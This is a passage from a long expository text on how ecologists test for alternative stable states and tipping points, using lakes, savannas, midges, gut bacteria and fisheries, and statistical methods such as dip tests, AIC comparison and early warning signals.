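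Two cultures on the same alternating flour supply developed different rhythms. Larvae peaked late in the 32-gram phase in one culture and early in the 8-gram phase in the other. A model predicted two stable cycles with these rhythms, one peaking at about 232 larvae and the other at about 100, separated by an unstable cycle. Henson and colleagues had estimated the model's parameters only from cultures with constant flour, so the model had not been fitted to the data it was meant to explain.

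This is evidence of random divergence, though weaker than the yeast results. One of the two cultures drifted close to the unstable cycle and ended the experiment in the other culture's basin, which the researchers attribute to chance births and deaths. Schröder and colleagues count the states as lasting 12 to 20 weeks, or about one population turnover. That may overstate the turnover, because 15% of adults die every two weeks in the fitted model, so about a fifth of them would still be alive after 20 weeks. The researchers did not deliberately perturb a culture or raise and lower the flour supply, and they relied on the model to assign cultures to basins. The same team had already confirmed a similar prediction in *Multiple Attractors, Saddles, and Population Dynamics in Periodic Habitats* (1999), an experiment it designed to produce two attractors.

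Van de Guchte, Burz and colleagues (2020), in *Alternative stable states in the intestinal ecosystem*, looked for alternative states in the guts of 58 rats. The rats lived in individual cages on a diet without crude fibre, which reduced the diversity of their gut bacteria. During three separate three-day periods over a month, they drank water containing 0 to 3% dextran sodium sulfate, a chemical that damages the gut's lining. Afterwards, all the rats lived under the same conditions again. The researchers reduced the bacteria in each stool sample to a single score, which captured 45% of the variation between samples, and found that the scores fell into two groups.

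Thirty-eight days after the last exposure, nearly all the untreated rats still had the original type of bacteria, while most rats in the 3% group had the alternative type. Of the ten rats in the 2% group, five had each type. The lasting effect on the 3% group supports non-recovery, and the split among identically treated rats supports random divergence. The experiment did not test for discontinuity, because each group received a different concentration.

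The results for individual rats are less clear. Of the five rats in the 2% group with the alternative type on the last sampling day, three still had the original type five days earlier. One untreated rat also had the alternative type from day 17 onward. Bistability allows for occasional switches, and Van de Guchte and colleagues propose that some combinations of bacteria and inflammation are only moderately stable. But because three of the five rats changed type so late, the even split may be temporary, with rats still moving between states. Longer sampling would help settle this. Housing the rats in individual cages could also have kept lost bacteria from returning, although overall diversity had recovered within ten days of the last exposure.

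### What makes a system testable?

Short generations make the biggest practical difference. The yeast in the chemostat went through five turnovers in 50 hours. The mussels in Paine's starfish experiment live for at least 7 to 20 years, so five turnovers would take 35 to 100 years or more. Populations of small organisms are also easy to replicate. Dai and colleagues followed at least 46 replicate populations when they measured fluctuations near the fold, while a lake manager may have only one lake.

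A good test also needs a driver that the experimenter can reverse and the organisms can't influence, such as pump speed. The experimenter should be able to start the system from almost any state, which is how the yeast experiment found its boundary. It also helps to keep outside variation low, since chance events can make the basins hard to distinguish, as they did for the beetles even in an incubator.

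Even a laboratory experiment can be inconclusive. *Biogeomorphic feedback between plant growth and flooding causes alternative stable states* (2016) grew alfalfa in an artificial channel and flooded it repeatedly. Seedlings survived only above certain thresholds of growth and below certain flood strengths, and after floods the ground tended to be either densely planted or bare. The paper calls these results empirical indications. That description is fair because a flood that kills nearly all weak seedlings and spares nearly all strong ones would leave the same pattern without a second stable state.

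Even a conclusive result is weak evidence of how common alternative states are in nature, because researchers often pick organisms and conditions that should produce them. Dai and colleagues chose sucrose to create an Allee effect, and in the 1999 beetle experiment, researchers altered the beetles' birth and death rates to reach conditions where the model predicted two attractors. The success rate of such experiments partly reflects how well researchers choose their systems.

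Schröder and colleagues add that laboratory communities are often artificial combinations of species, and that the variation a laboratory excludes might prevent a second state from forming outdoors. That variation might instead only make a second state harder to detect. If disturbances come more than once per turnover, a natural system may never settle into a stable state. Alternative basins of attraction can still matter, because they affect which way the system moves between disturbances.

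## Does a two-peaked distribution show two stable states?

Ecologists who survey many sites often treat two clusters in the data as a sign of two stable states. Suppose a thousand model lakes all have b = 1 and a load of 0.5, and the weather keeps pushing their nutrient levels up and down. Lakes soon move away from the unstable state at 1.00, so a survey should find many near 0.50 and 1.45 and few in between. The gap would then mark the border between the basins.

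An exact version exists for the simplest kind of disturbance. In the picture of a ball on a hilly surface, let U(x) be the height of the surface, and let random pushes have the same strength σ at every x. After a long time, the share of sites near each value of x is:

p(x) ∝ exp(−2U(x)/σ²)

The peaks of p lie over the valleys of U, and the gap between them lies over the hilltop. This assumes that all sites share the same surface and have had time to spread out across it, that disturbances do not depend on the state, and that the measurements are accurate. If any of these assumptions is wrong, two peaks can appear in a system with one stable state.

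### Two peaks without bistability

In the simplest case, the driver's own distribution has two peaks. For example, half the lakes in a region might receive farm runoff and have a load of 0.7, while the rest lie in woodland and have a load of 0.3. Each load allows only one stable state, so the farm lakes settle at 1.68 and the woodland lakes at 0.30.

A steep monostable response, like that of the lakes with b = 2.1, can produce a gap even if the driver is evenly spread. If the loads of such lakes are spread evenly from 1.0 to 2.2, their nutrient levels range from about 0.48 to 1.51. Levels between 0.85 and 1.10, where the response is steep, make up about a quarter of that range, but only about 5% of the lakes have them.

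Comparing lakes with the same load would expose this, but the loads have to match quite closely. Among lakes with loads between 1.54 and 1.66, values still range from 0.80 to 1.15, and about five in six are below 0.90 or above 1.05.

Sites that match on one driver may differ in another that nobody measured. *Reassessing the alternative ecosystem states proposition in the African savanna-forest domain* (Higgins, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a simulated landscape where soil moisture alone determines the vegetation. Forest grows where moisture is at least 0.4, and savanna grows elsewhere. Rain makes the soil wetter, and valleys hold more water than hilltops. A researcher who records only rainfall will find both forest and savanna at intermediate rainfall and may conclude that both are stable there. A statistical model that also includes whether each site is on a hill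 or in a valley correctly predicts the vegetation at every site.

Cycles can also produce two peaks, because a smoothly oscillating quantity changes most slowly near its top and bottom. If many lakes follow a sine wave between 0 and 100, each at a different stage, about 41% are in the top or bottom tenth of the range at any moment, compared with 13% in the middle fifth. Individuals can also split into two groups while the population has a single equilibrium, as skills do in a model of AI adoption discussed under "How could dependence on AI become self-sustaining?"

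### Savanna and forest

Savanna grass dries out and burns, and the fires kill young trees. A closed forest canopy shades out the grass, which deprives fires of fuel. These feedbacks could make savanna and forest alternative stable states, and in 2011 two papers in *Science* looked for evidence of this in satellite data. Both used a version of MODIS Vegetation Continuous Fields that estimates the percentage of tree cover in each 500-metre-wide square of land.

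Staver, Archibald and Levin (2011), in *The Global Extent and Determinants of Savanna and Forest*, found two peaks in the distribution of tree cover where 1,000 to 2,500 mm of rain fell a year and the dry season lasted less than seven months. Under those conditions, only fire distinguished savanna from forest. Marina Hirota and colleagues found three peaks at intermediate rainfall. *Tropical tree cover in a heterogeneous environment* (2019) puts the savanna peak at about 20% cover, the forest peak at about 80%, and Hirota's additional treeless peak near zero. Staver's team probably missed the treeless peak because it excluded areas of bare soil.

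The first major objection was that the satellite product can create gaps in the distribution of tree cover even when the true cover is evenly spread. Hanan, Tredennick and colleagues (2013) used simulated data to argue this in *Analysis of stable states in global savannas*. The product uses a regression tree, which sorts satellite readings into groups through a series of thresholds and then estimates the tree cover of each group. With only a few groups, the estimates cluster around a few values.

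Staver and Hansen (2015), in a comment also titled *Analysis of stable states in global savannas*, replied that the simulation was too crude because its tree had 9 nodes, while the real one had 109. They also examined the product's errors and concluded that its calibration did not explain the split between low and high cover. But they conceded that the product was poorly resolved below about 20 to 30% cover and could not reliably show separate peaks there. This limitation undermines the distinction between treeless land and savanna, because both peaks lie in or near that range. Hanan and colleagues accepted several points in a 2015 response but remained unconvinced that a discontinuous method should be used to test for gaps.

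In *MODIS VCF should not be used to detect discontinuities in tree cover*, Gerard, Hooftman and colleagues (2017) then found a different problem, in the data used to train the regression tree. The product's makers had classified squares 30 metres wide as having 0, 25, 50 or 80% cover, and then averaged these values over much larger squares. A large square with 39% cover throughout would count as 25%, and one with 42% as 50%. In simulations, this produced gaps at 8 to 18%, 33 to 45% and 55 to 75% cover, the last of which lies between the savanna and forest peaks.

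A comparison from Zambia supports Gerard and colleagues' argument. Tree-cover maps made without the early rounding followed the smooth gradient in independent measurements, while the standard product had too few values near 10% and 40%. But the bias does not arise everywhere, and the fact that it can create a gap near 60% does not show how much of the observed gap it explains.

Other data have not settled the matter. Bathiany, Kim and Boers (2025), in *Multiple modes in tropical tree cover*, note that newer high-resolution maps show widely scattered tree-cover values without obvious separate peaks. *Floristic evidence for alternative biome states in tropical Africa* (2020) identified savanna and forest by their tree species instead of by tree cover, and found that both could occur in a zone with 700 to 1,900 mm of rain a year. In 2023, Higgins and other colleagues used the same species surveys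 with different climate variables and statistical methods, and found a much smaller zone.

Aleman, Staver and colleagues (2023), in a *Comment on "Limited climatic space for alternative ecosystem states in Africa"*, objected that the survey sites were not a random sample and that predictions look accurate mainly because very dry and very wet places are easy to classify. In their example, rainfall alone classified 83% of sites correctly, but only 59% of those with 1,000 to 1,500 mm of rain, which is little better than guessing. This is a good objection to relying on overall accuracy. But rainfall would also be a poor predictor in the landscape of hills and valleys, so the 59% is not evidence for bistability either.

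Bathiany and colleagues asked whether environmental differences could plausibly explain the peaks. In a simple model with only one stable state, they multiplied the effects of two environmental variables, each with a bell-shaped distribution, and got three peaks. In more realistic vegetation models without fire, they could get a separate savanna peak only if one of the inputs itself had two peaks. In parts of South America with 1,600 to 2,200 mm of rain, they could not separate savanna from forest by temperature, rainfall seasonality, two kinds of radiation, soil depth or soil type.

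They conclude that the evidence leans against a purely environmental explanation. But they used the disputed MODIS product, so their result does not resolve Gerard and colleagues' objection. They also note that an earlier study did separate the peaks using different rainfall data and another measure of seasonality. Fire could also matter without creating a second stable state. In one model with a single stable state, three peaks appeared because tree deaths were highest at intermediate productivity, where fires are likely to be worst.

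Higgins and colleagues also reviewed 12 results from African field studies, mostly experiments that kept fire out or burned plots regularly. Seven were consistent with alternative states and five were not, but none showed that the new state was stable. Evidence from past climates is also disputed. Aleman and colleagues point to forests that spread during a wet period and did not retreat when rainfall declined about 5,500 years ago. Higgins and colleagues call the record mixed because vegetation at some sites followed the climate, while at others factors besides rainfall may have kept it unchanged.

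Fire clearly affects where savanna grows, but researchers dispute how much land, if any, could hold either savanna or forest under the same conditions. Some modellers still start from the two peaks in satellite data. *Spatial modeling of forest-savanna bistability* (2026), for example, cites two peaks in sub-Saharan Africa where rainfall is 1,000 to 2,000 mm.

### Shallow lakes

The 2023 study by Thomas Davidson and colleagues used 2,986 summer averages from 902 shallow lakes. They covered phosphorus, nitrogen and chlorophyll, a pigment that indicates how much algae the water contains. The study compared averages over different lengths of time. Ice cover the previous winter or a change in fish numbers can push a lake away from its usual condition in any one summer, and averaging several summers should reduce this scatter. If lakes have two stable states, the longer averages should separate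 into two clouds, and a single line relating chlorophyll to nutrients should fit them no better than it fits single summers. If lakes have only one stable state, the longer averages should lie closer to the line.

To check this reasoning, the team simulated lakes of both kinds. Chlorophyll averaged 40x in lakes with one state, where x is the nutrient concentration, and either 40x or 50 + 120x in lakes with two. A third of the two-state data came from each state, and the rest came from lakes that could switch between them. The averaging method distinguished the two cases, but the simulated states were far apart, with average chlorophyll levels of 40 and 170 at x = 1. The test therefore does not show that the method would detect a smaller difference.

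The real lakes resembled the simulation with one state. Nutrients explained more of the variation in chlorophyll as the averaging period increased from one year to three, and more than 80% of it when the period was five years. No second peak appeared in the chlorophyll values or in their deviations from the line. But only 99 lakes had enough data for a five-year average, and only 27 of those had the intermediate nutrient levels where alternative states are most likely. Those 27 showed no signs of two peaks either, but two peaks could easily go undetected in such a small sample.

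A more serious weakness is that the study related chlorophyll to the nutrient concentration in the water, which is a state variable, and not to the nutrient load. Suppose chlorophyll is proportional to x in the lake equation. At a load of 0.5, the clear lakes (x = 0.50) and the turbid lakes (x = 1.45) would lie on the same straight line in a plot of chlorophyll against concentration. The line would explain all the variation in chlorophyll even though every lake had two stable states.

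The missing second peak is therefore better evidence than the close fit. In the model with b = 1, no lake settles between about 0.77 and 1.20 at any load, so chlorophyll levels should have a gap there. But real lakes differ in depth and in how quickly water flows through them, so their gaps could lie at different levels and disappear when researchers pool the data.

In a conference abstract, Davidson and Sayer add sediment evidence from three lakes, where decades of gradual biological change preceded the loss of submerged plants. In a press release, *Major limnology paradigm questioned by new study* (2023), the team limits its conclusion to temperate lakes and argues that changing the fish stock cannot keep lakes clear in the long term. Lake experiments test that last claim more directly. A week after the paper, the journal published an *Author Correction* by Davidson, Sayer and colleagues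 (2023), which fixed only rounding errors in one table.

### Testing for two peaks

Researchers can use the dip test, which J. A. and P. M. Hartigan published in 1985, to check whether an apparent gap is due to chance. The test finds the single-peaked distribution closest to the data and measures the largest difference between their cumulative curves. If a single-peaked distribution would rarely produce a difference that large, the data probably have more than one peak.

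Another approach is to fit a mixture model, which describes the data as a sum of bell curves. Researchers check whether two curves fit the data enough better than one to justify the extra parameters. Two curves can fit better even when the data have only one peak, because two equally large curves with the same spread form a single peak unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. Two curves can also fit better when the data come from a single lopsided distribution, which is common for quantities like chlorophyll.

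In their usual forms, both methods assume that the observations are independent. Neighbouring satellite squares tend to be similar, so a million squares contain much less information than a million separate forests. With samples that large, even a small calibration error can produce a statistically significant gap. Neither method identifies the cause of the peaks. To investigate the cause, researchers look for peaks among sites with nearly the same driver values, but this can rule out only the drivers they measured.

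Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring alternative ecosystem states with field survey data*, propose a six-part procedure for surveys: sampling sites, choosing state variables, selecting environmental factors, testing for alternative states, determining the drivers, and inferring the mechanisms that maintain each state. For savanna and forest, this would mean choosing a reliable measure of tree cover and recording soil and topography before looking for peaks. Chen and colleagues still consider controlled experiments the gold standard, and recommend surveys partly because experiments take so long.

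A single survey cannot establish that a site could hold both states, or that either state would last. If loggers cleared half of a forest ten years ago, a survey will find two peaks in tree height, even if the whole forest is returning to the same state. Repeated surveys help. *Hydroclimatic adaptation critical to the resilience of tropical forests* (2022) sampled a million squares in each of South America and Africa, and compared their average tree cover in 2000–2002 with that in 2017–2019. Squares with 30 to 60% cover changed most, as expected if intermediate cover is unstable. However, squares near 0 or 100% have less room to change, and the satellite product's errors may vary with tree cover. A stronger test would check whether squares just above the gap gained trees while those just below it lost them, under the same rainfall and fire management.

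## Does an abrupt change show that a system has tipped?

Unlike a one-off survey of many sites, a record over time follows a single system as it changes. Between 5,000 and 6,000 years ago, the vegetation of the Sahara collapsed after thousands of years of slow decline. Scheffer and Carpenter illustrate the collapse with a sharp rise in the dust that settled on the seabed off the African coast. A smooth shift in the Earth's orbit drove the collapse, which was abrupt by comparison even if it took a century. But the collapse could have happened whether or not a green Sahara and a desert were both stable under the same orbit.

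### Four causes of a jump

The simplest cause of an abrupt change in a system is an abrupt change in its driver. If a new sewage pipe doubles a lake's nutrient load in a year, the nutrient level jumps even without any feedback. If the town then reduces the load in small steps, the level falls in small steps. Sometimes nobody has plotted the driver that jumped. In the Bering Sea, the relationship between the stock of yellowfin sole and the number of young fish differed between the 1980s and the 1990s, which could suggest two states. Overland, Rodionov and colleagues (2008), in *North Pacific regime shifts*, attribute the difference to a change in the winds.

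With a steep monostable response, the driver can change gradually, and the state goes back through the same values when the driver reverses.

A system can move between two basins by chance, without a lasting change in the driver. If a storm pushes the model lake with b = 1 into the turbid basin, there is no change in load to undo. The lake stays turbid until another disturbance pushes it back across the border between the basins or someone cuts the load below 0.39.

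At a fold, the change in the driver is enough by itself to cause the shift, but because of hysteresis, undoing that change does not return the lake to its earlier state. *Early warning of critical transitions* (2026) points out that random variation can trigger the shift early. A lake with a rising load might therefore turn turbid at 0.58 on one occasion and at 0.63 on another.

Only the last two causes, chance moves and folds, require two stable states. Theorists also recognise rate-induced tipping, in which the speed of the driver's change causes the shift. *Quantifying combined rate- and noise-induced transitions in a multiscale system* (2026) notes that such a shift can be reversible. The lake equation cannot tip this way if the load stays below the fold. Its clear states all lie below 0.77 and its unstable states all lie above it, so a lake that lags behind a fast rise in load is still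 in the clear basin. Where rate-induced tipping is possible, repeating the change more slowly would help to identify it.

### Two lakes with similar records

Suppose the load rises and then falls in two lakes, one with b = 1 and the other with b = 2.1. The lakes have time to settle at each stage.

| Stage | Load (b = 1) | Nutrient (b = 1) | Load (b = 2.1) | Nutrient (b = 2.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
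| Before the rise | 0.60 | 0.62 | 1.50 | 0.76 |
| After the rise | 0.70 | 1.68 | 1.70 | 1.19 |
| Original load restored | 0.60 | 1.57 | 1.50 | 0.76 |
| Load cut further | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.30 | 0.63 |

In both lakes, a modest increase in load raises the nutrient level sharply. The jump is bigger in the first lake, but someone who did not already know the equation could learn little from its size. Restoring the load shows the difference between the lakes, because the lake with b = 2.1 returns to 0.76 while the lake with b = 1 stays turbid.

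The equation explains why the second lake comes so close to a jump. If f(x) is the recycling term, a settled lake satisfies a = bx − f(x). A small change in load therefore changes the nutrient level by this much per unit of load:

dx/da = 1 / (b − f′(x))

Here f′(x) is the slope of the recycling curve. Far from the threshold the slope is close to zero, so with b = 2.1 the response is about 1/2.1, or 0.48. Near a load of 1.60 the slope reaches 2.03 and the response is about 15, roughly 30 times as large. With b = 1 the denominator falls to zero at x = 0.77, where the fold occurs.

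In practice, a very steep response differs little from a very small hysteresis. A lake with b = 2 has two folds, at loads of about 1.500 and 1.501. No field study could detect that gap, and a lake manager would have little reason to care about it.

Lag can also make the comparison misleading, because the lake with b = 2.1 recovers very slowly near a load of 1.60. A reduction in load that is slow enough elsewhere can be too fast in this steep range, so that the lake stays above its stable level for a while and appears to show hysteresis.

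To address the same problem, Matos, Flores and colleagues (2020), in *Critical transitions in rainfall manipulation experiments on grasslands*, propose lowering a grassland's water supply in steps until the grassland collapses, then raising the supply again. Each step could take one growing season for annual grasses, but perennial ones might need 10 to 20 years to settle. They also propose sheltering the plots from all rain and watering them artificially, because a natural drought would otherwise change the treatment. On a site that normally gets 1,200 mm of rain a year, a 10% cut should leave 1,080 mm, but in a year with only 1,000 mm it leaves 900 mm.

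A detailed record of the jump can provide further evidence. Scheffer and Carpenter mention a statistical method that relies on a system speeding up as it moves away from an unstable state. At a constant load of 0.5, a lake with b = 1 that a storm has pushed to x = 1.05 initially rises at about 0.05 per unit of time. The rate increases to 0.11 near x = 1.2, then falls as the lake approaches 1.45. With b = 2.1 and a constant load, the lake can only slow down as it approaches its stable level. Speeding up is no use as evidence if the load is still rising, because a changing load can speed up either lake.

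### Comparing models of a time series

Researchers often cannot reverse the driver and have only a record of what happened. In that case, they can fit one model with a single attractor and another with several, and compare how well each explains the record.

Each model is fitted with the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. That probability is the model's likelihood. Statisticians usually report −2 times its logarithm (−2LL), so a lower number means a better fit. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) corrects for extra parameters by adding 2 to −2LL for each parameter in the model.

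Suppose a one-attractor model has 4 parameters and a −2LL of 100, while a two-attractor model has 6 parameters and a −2LL of 93. Their AIC scores are 108 and 105, so the two-attractor model leads by 3. To see how often a lead that large would arise by chance in a system with one attractor, the researchers simulate a thousand records from the one-attractor model, each as long and as noisy as the real one, and fit both models to each. If the two-attractor model leads by 3 or more in 200 of them, the false-alarm rate for a lead of that size is one in five.

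Before interpreting the real data, analysts should also simulate data from the two-attractor model and fit both models to it. If the comparison rarely selects the two-attractor model even when that model generated the data, the record is too short or too noisy to settle the question, and a real-data result favoring the one-attractor model is no evidence against alternative states.

### The midges of Lake Mývatn

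Ives, Einarsson and colleagues (2008), in *High-amplitude fluctuations and alternative dynamical states of midges in Lake Myvatn*, used model comparison to study midges in a lake in northern Iceland. They had trapped adults of one species on its shore since 1977. The numbers vary by almost six orders of magnitude, in irregular cycles of four to seven years. The larvae eat algae and detritus (dead organic matter) on the lake bed. Adults get smaller for several generations before each crash, which suggests that the larvae run short of food.

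Without random variation, their equation for the midges is:

x(t+1) = r × x(t) × (1 + x(t)/R(t))^(−q)

Here x is the number of midges in a generation, R is the food supply, r is the growth rate when food is plentiful, and q sets how strongly crowding reduces growth. Two more equations describe the algae and the detritus. A tiny influx of both from parts of the lake where few midges live lets the algae recover after the midges have eaten everything.

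The fitted model has two attractors. In one the midge population is steady and fairly high, and in the other it goes through enormous cycles. Adding random variation made the simulated population move between the two basins, which would explain the irregular timing of the real crashes.

They compared this model with two that cannot have alternative states. The Gompertz model is linear in the logarithms of the three quantities, and the Lotka–Volterra model can produce cycles. The AIC scores below are calculated from the published likelihoods and parameter counts.

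| Model | Parameters | −2LL | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midge–algae–detritus | 12 | 156.2 | 180.2 |
| Gompertz | 15 | 174.7 | 204.7 |
| Lotka–Volterra | 15 | 185.5 | 215.5 |

The midge model fits the data much better than the others, with fewer parameters. After correction for measurement error, it also explained 74% of the variation in population change between generations, compared with 57% and 38% for the other two. But the three models differ in much more than their number of attractors, so the midge model could fit better because it describes feeding more accurately, whether or not the real population has two attractors.

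A second test addresses this by using only the midge model. The best-fitting value of q was 0.903, and below 0.737 the steady state disappears, leaving only the cycle. When Ives and colleagues forced q low enough to remove the steady state, −2LL rose by 6.34, a difference that should occur by chance less than 1.2% of the time. They call the test conservative because, with random variation, the cycle-only version still lingers near where the steady state used to be. The two versions therefore produce similar records, which are hard to tell apart with only about 30 years of midge data.

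The data also covered only the midges, so the algae, detritus and influx had to be inferred using the model. A later study, *Identifying consumer–resource population dynamics using paleoecological data*, partly fills this gap by using sediment cores to reconstruct 26 years of both midges and algae. The 2008 model, with similar parameter values, also fitted a shorter record from a nearby lake.

On this evidence, alternative states at Mývatn are plausible, but nobody has tested for them by experiment. In the model, crashes are deeper when less food drifts in. Dredging that began in 1967 may have reduced this influx by creating hollows that trap organic particles. Someone could check the model if the hollows filled in, because the crashes should then become milder.

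### Memory and the North Pacific

Random variation can look like a series of regime shifts if the system has memory. The simplest model of this is:

X(t) = ρX(t−1) + ε(t)

X is the departure from the long-term average, ε is a new random shock each year, and ρ is the share of last year's departure that remains. With ρ = 0.8, about half of a departure remains after three years. The series can stay above or below its average for long periods even though nothing about the system has changed. Climate scientists call this red noise. Beaulieu and Killick (2018) describe how it arises in the climate, where the ocean responds slowly to random weather.

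The best-known dispute concerns the Pacific Decadal Oscillation (PDO), an index of sea surface temperature in the North Pacific that changed sign in 1976–77, which many researchers called a regime shift. Rudnick and Davis (2003), in *Red noise and regime shifts*, generated independent random series with the same mix of fast and slow variation as the PDO. A method that others had used to identify regime shifts by combining many records was likely to find them in the random series too. Combining records can easily create a step. For example, if half the records fall at a chosen date and an analyst turns those upside down so that all of them rise, the average will also rise at that date.

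Rudnick and Davis's result was a criticism of the method. They pointed out in *Comment on 'Regime shifts and red noise in the North Pacific'* (2006) that they had not concluded whether true regimes exist.

Rodionov (2006), in *Use of prewhitening in climate regime shift detection*, tested a different method on simulated series of 100 values that contained no shift. The method should have reported a false shift in 10% of them, but at ρ = 0.8 it did so in almost 50%. Removing the estimated memory before the test brought the rate back to about 10% for values of ρ up to 0.6, but it also made real shifts much harder to detect. When he added a real shift of two standard deviations, the corrected test found it 90% of the time in series without memory, but only 25% at ρ = 0.6.

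The PDO shifts of 1948 and 1976 remained significant after this correction. Rodionov estimated ρ at 0.46, and it would have had to be at least 0.8 to account for them. He therefore thinks the PDO is probably more than red noise. But he estimated ρ from 12-year stretches to keep the shifts from inflating it. Such short stretches can miss memory that lasts for decades, and with stretches longer than 27 years his estimate rose to about 0.60.

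Overland and colleagues report a comparison of three models of the Pacific Decadal Oscillation (PDO), using 104 years of data. The first model switched between fixed levels, the second was red noise, and the third had weaker but longer-lasting memory than red noise. All three fitted the data and were equally simple. Telling them apart would take several hundred years of data.

Chavez, Ryan and colleagues (2003), in *From Anchovies to Sardines and Back*, interpret the same events as part of an oscillation of about 50 years. The Pacific was cool from about 1900 to 1925 and from 1950 to 1975, and warm for about 25 years after each of those periods. Sardines flourished in the warm phases and anchovies in the cool ones. Sardine catches rose and fell together off Japan, California, Peru and Chile, which is hard to explain by fishing in any one place. Off Peru, the sardine catch fell from 4 million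 tons in the late 1980s to 40,000 in 2001, while the anchovies recovered.

Schröder and colleagues accept this reading, which is a good reason to doubt that the 1976–77 shift was a move between alternative stable states. But the instrumental record contains only two full cycles, and red noise can produce two slow swings by chance. Chavez and colleagues also found that some indices changed quickly in the 1970s and others gradually, so whether the shift looks abrupt depends on which index is plotted.

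### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods are designed to get more out of limited data. *Reconstructing ecological community dynamics from limited observations* (2025) combines many short records into one estimate of how a system moves from each starting point. To test the method, it cut a record of 60,000 measurements from Lake Mendota in Wisconsin down to ten short series of five measurements each. The earlier result from the full record fell within the new method's 95% uncertainty range.

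That is encouraging, but the 50 points were spread evenly over the full range of the data, and a field team taking 50 measurements could not arrange that. Combining records from different subjects is also risky. The same work uses two to six samples of gut bacteria from each of 128 people. If those people differ in diet, each could have one stable state of their own, and the combined data could still appear to show two.

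*Early warning of critical transitions* addresses the difference between gradual and abrupt change. Its simplest example compares dx/dt = μx − x³ with dx/dt = μx + x³. When μ is slightly negative, both systems return to zero after a small disturbance at almost the same speed. As μ passes zero, the first system moves away from zero gradually, while the second jumps. The equations differ only in the sign of the x³ term, and this term is tiny for small fluctuations. With μ = −0.5 and x = 0.1, it is 2% of the size of μx. The method tries to estimate this term from noisy observations before the transition. The paper tests it on synthetic data.

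*Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (2026) compares an ordinary trend in the size of fluctuations with the accelerating growth expected near a threshold. In simulations, this method had high detection rates and few false alarms. However, some of the thresholds it covers lead to continuous change, so a positive result does not establish that the system has alternative stable states.

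### How much data is enough?

A record needs several transitions to show that a system has tipped, because a single jump fits almost any explanation. Scheffer and Carpenter noted in 2003 that all the available tests required long time series with many shifts. The newer methods may work with shorter records, but a record that never leaves one basin still provides little information about the other.

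Researchers also need to measure the driver. Suppose a lake turned turbid at pollution loads of 0.58, 0.61 and 0.63, and cleared at 0.42 and 0.44. The gap between the two groups would be good evidence of hysteresis if lag could not explain it. Without the load measurements, the same five jumps could equally be responses to five sudden changes in pollution. The fit to school-test results offered as evidence of an AI threshold, discussed under "How could dependence on AI become self-sustaining?", needs to meet the same standard.

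Finally, the driver must both increase and decrease. On Georges Bank, off New England, the haddock population did not return to its earlier level after fishing was cut back, according to Overland and colleagues. A record that ended before the cut could not have shown this. But a single incomplete recovery may just be slow, or another driver may have changed in the meantime. Further cuts and increases in fishing would help distinguish these explanations, if the fleet and the haddock population could withstand them.

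## Does slow recovery show that a system is near a tipping point or locked in?

Slow recovery alone does not show that a system is near a tipping point or locked in, and the haddock of Georges Bank illustrate how easily people can read too much into it. A population that takes longer and longer to recover from disturbances may be approaching a fold, but a system with only one stable state can slow down just as much. A population that hardly recovers at all may have settled into a second stable state, but a state can last for a long time without being stable.

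### Why recovery slows near a fold

A small disturbance to a stable state shrinks as exp(−rt), where t is time and r is the recovery rate. In the lake equation, r = b − f′(x), the loss rate minus the slope of the recycling curve. With b = 1, the clear state's recovery rate is about 0.93 at a load of 0.5, 0.73 at 0.6 and 0.35 at 0.65, and it reaches zero at the fold. Ecologists call this decline critical slowing down.

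Researchers can look for slow recovery without disturbing the lake themselves, because the weather constantly disturbs it. If they take measurements one time unit apart, a fraction exp(−r) of any departure from the stable state remains at the next measurement. The correlation between successive measurements is therefore exp(−r), which rises from 0.37 to 0.90 as the recovery rate r falls from 1 to 0.1. Departures also accumulate more when recovery is slower. Under random shocks of constant strength σ, the variance of the state is σ²/(2r), so the same fall in r makes the variance ten times as large.

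Analysts calculate the correlation and variance within a window that slides along the record, then test whether they rise over time. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, recommend trying several window lengths because short windows give noisy estimates and long ones can hide recent changes.

The lake with b = 2.1 produces the same signals. As its recovery rate falls to 0.07 near a load of 1.60, the correlation rises from 0.12 to 0.93 and the variance grows about thirtyfold. This lake responds steeply, but it has only one stable state at each load and therefore no fold. If the load keeps rising, recovery speeds up again. A manager who saw the correlation climb above 0.9 could not tell from that alone whether the lake had a fold.

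Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013), in *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*, showed this with a standard model of grazed vegetation. They varied only how much vegetation the land could support. At the highest value, rising grazing pressure led to a fold. At an intermediate value, the vegetation declined sharply but continuously, and at the lowest it declined gradually. The standard deviation and the correlation rose in all three cases, though less steeply in the gradual one, where the recovery rate never reached zero.

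The same signals have also been found before a transcritical bifurcation and before predator–prey cycles begin. How the state itself changes may be more informative. It usually changes little before a fold, while a population visibly declines toward zero before a transcritical bifurcation, and disturbances die out in shrinking oscillations before cycles begin.

### What the indicator does measure

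Several of Kéfi's co-authors, including Scheffer and Dakos, had helped develop these indicators, and the paper defends a more modest use of them. Slower recovery shows that a system is becoming more sensitive to disturbance, whatever kind of change follows, so it can warn of declining stability even where nobody expects an abrupt shift.

The lake equation supports this defence. The lake's response to a small change in load is 1/(b − f′(x)), which equals 1/r, so the more slowly the lake recovers, the more strongly it responds to added nutrients. The manager would want to know this even though the change is reversible.

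But sensitivity to small disturbances is only one meaning of resilience, and in Nolting and Abbott's lake the state that recovered faster was also easier to leave. Kéfi and colleagues add that the indicators do not measure the distance to a transition and can only be interpreted against a baseline. In *Spatial early warning signals for impending regime shifts*, Nijp, Temme and colleagues (2019) therefore call for evidence of alternative states, from observations or a mechanistic model, before anyone uses such signals to predict a shift.

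Variance can also rise when recovery has not slowed. If the weather becomes more erratic and σ doubles, the variance quadruples at the same r. Changing the measuring instrument can have a similar effect. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend measuring recovery directly where possible, by disturbing the system slightly and timing its return.

A system can also tip without researchers detecting any slowing first. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013) found that in fairly simple ecological models a population can collapse at a fold without the usual warning signals. When a system has several state variables, only some combination of them slows down, and the variable researchers measure may contribute little to that combination. Slowing is also absent when a sudden shock or chance variation pushes the system out of its basin, or when the driver changes too fast for the system to follow.

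### The bias from studying known collapses

Researchers have often tested warning signals on historical records that end in a collapse. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) argues that choosing such records can make the signals look better than they are. The prosecutor's fallacy mistakes the chance that an innocent person would match the evidence for the chance that a person who matches it is innocent.

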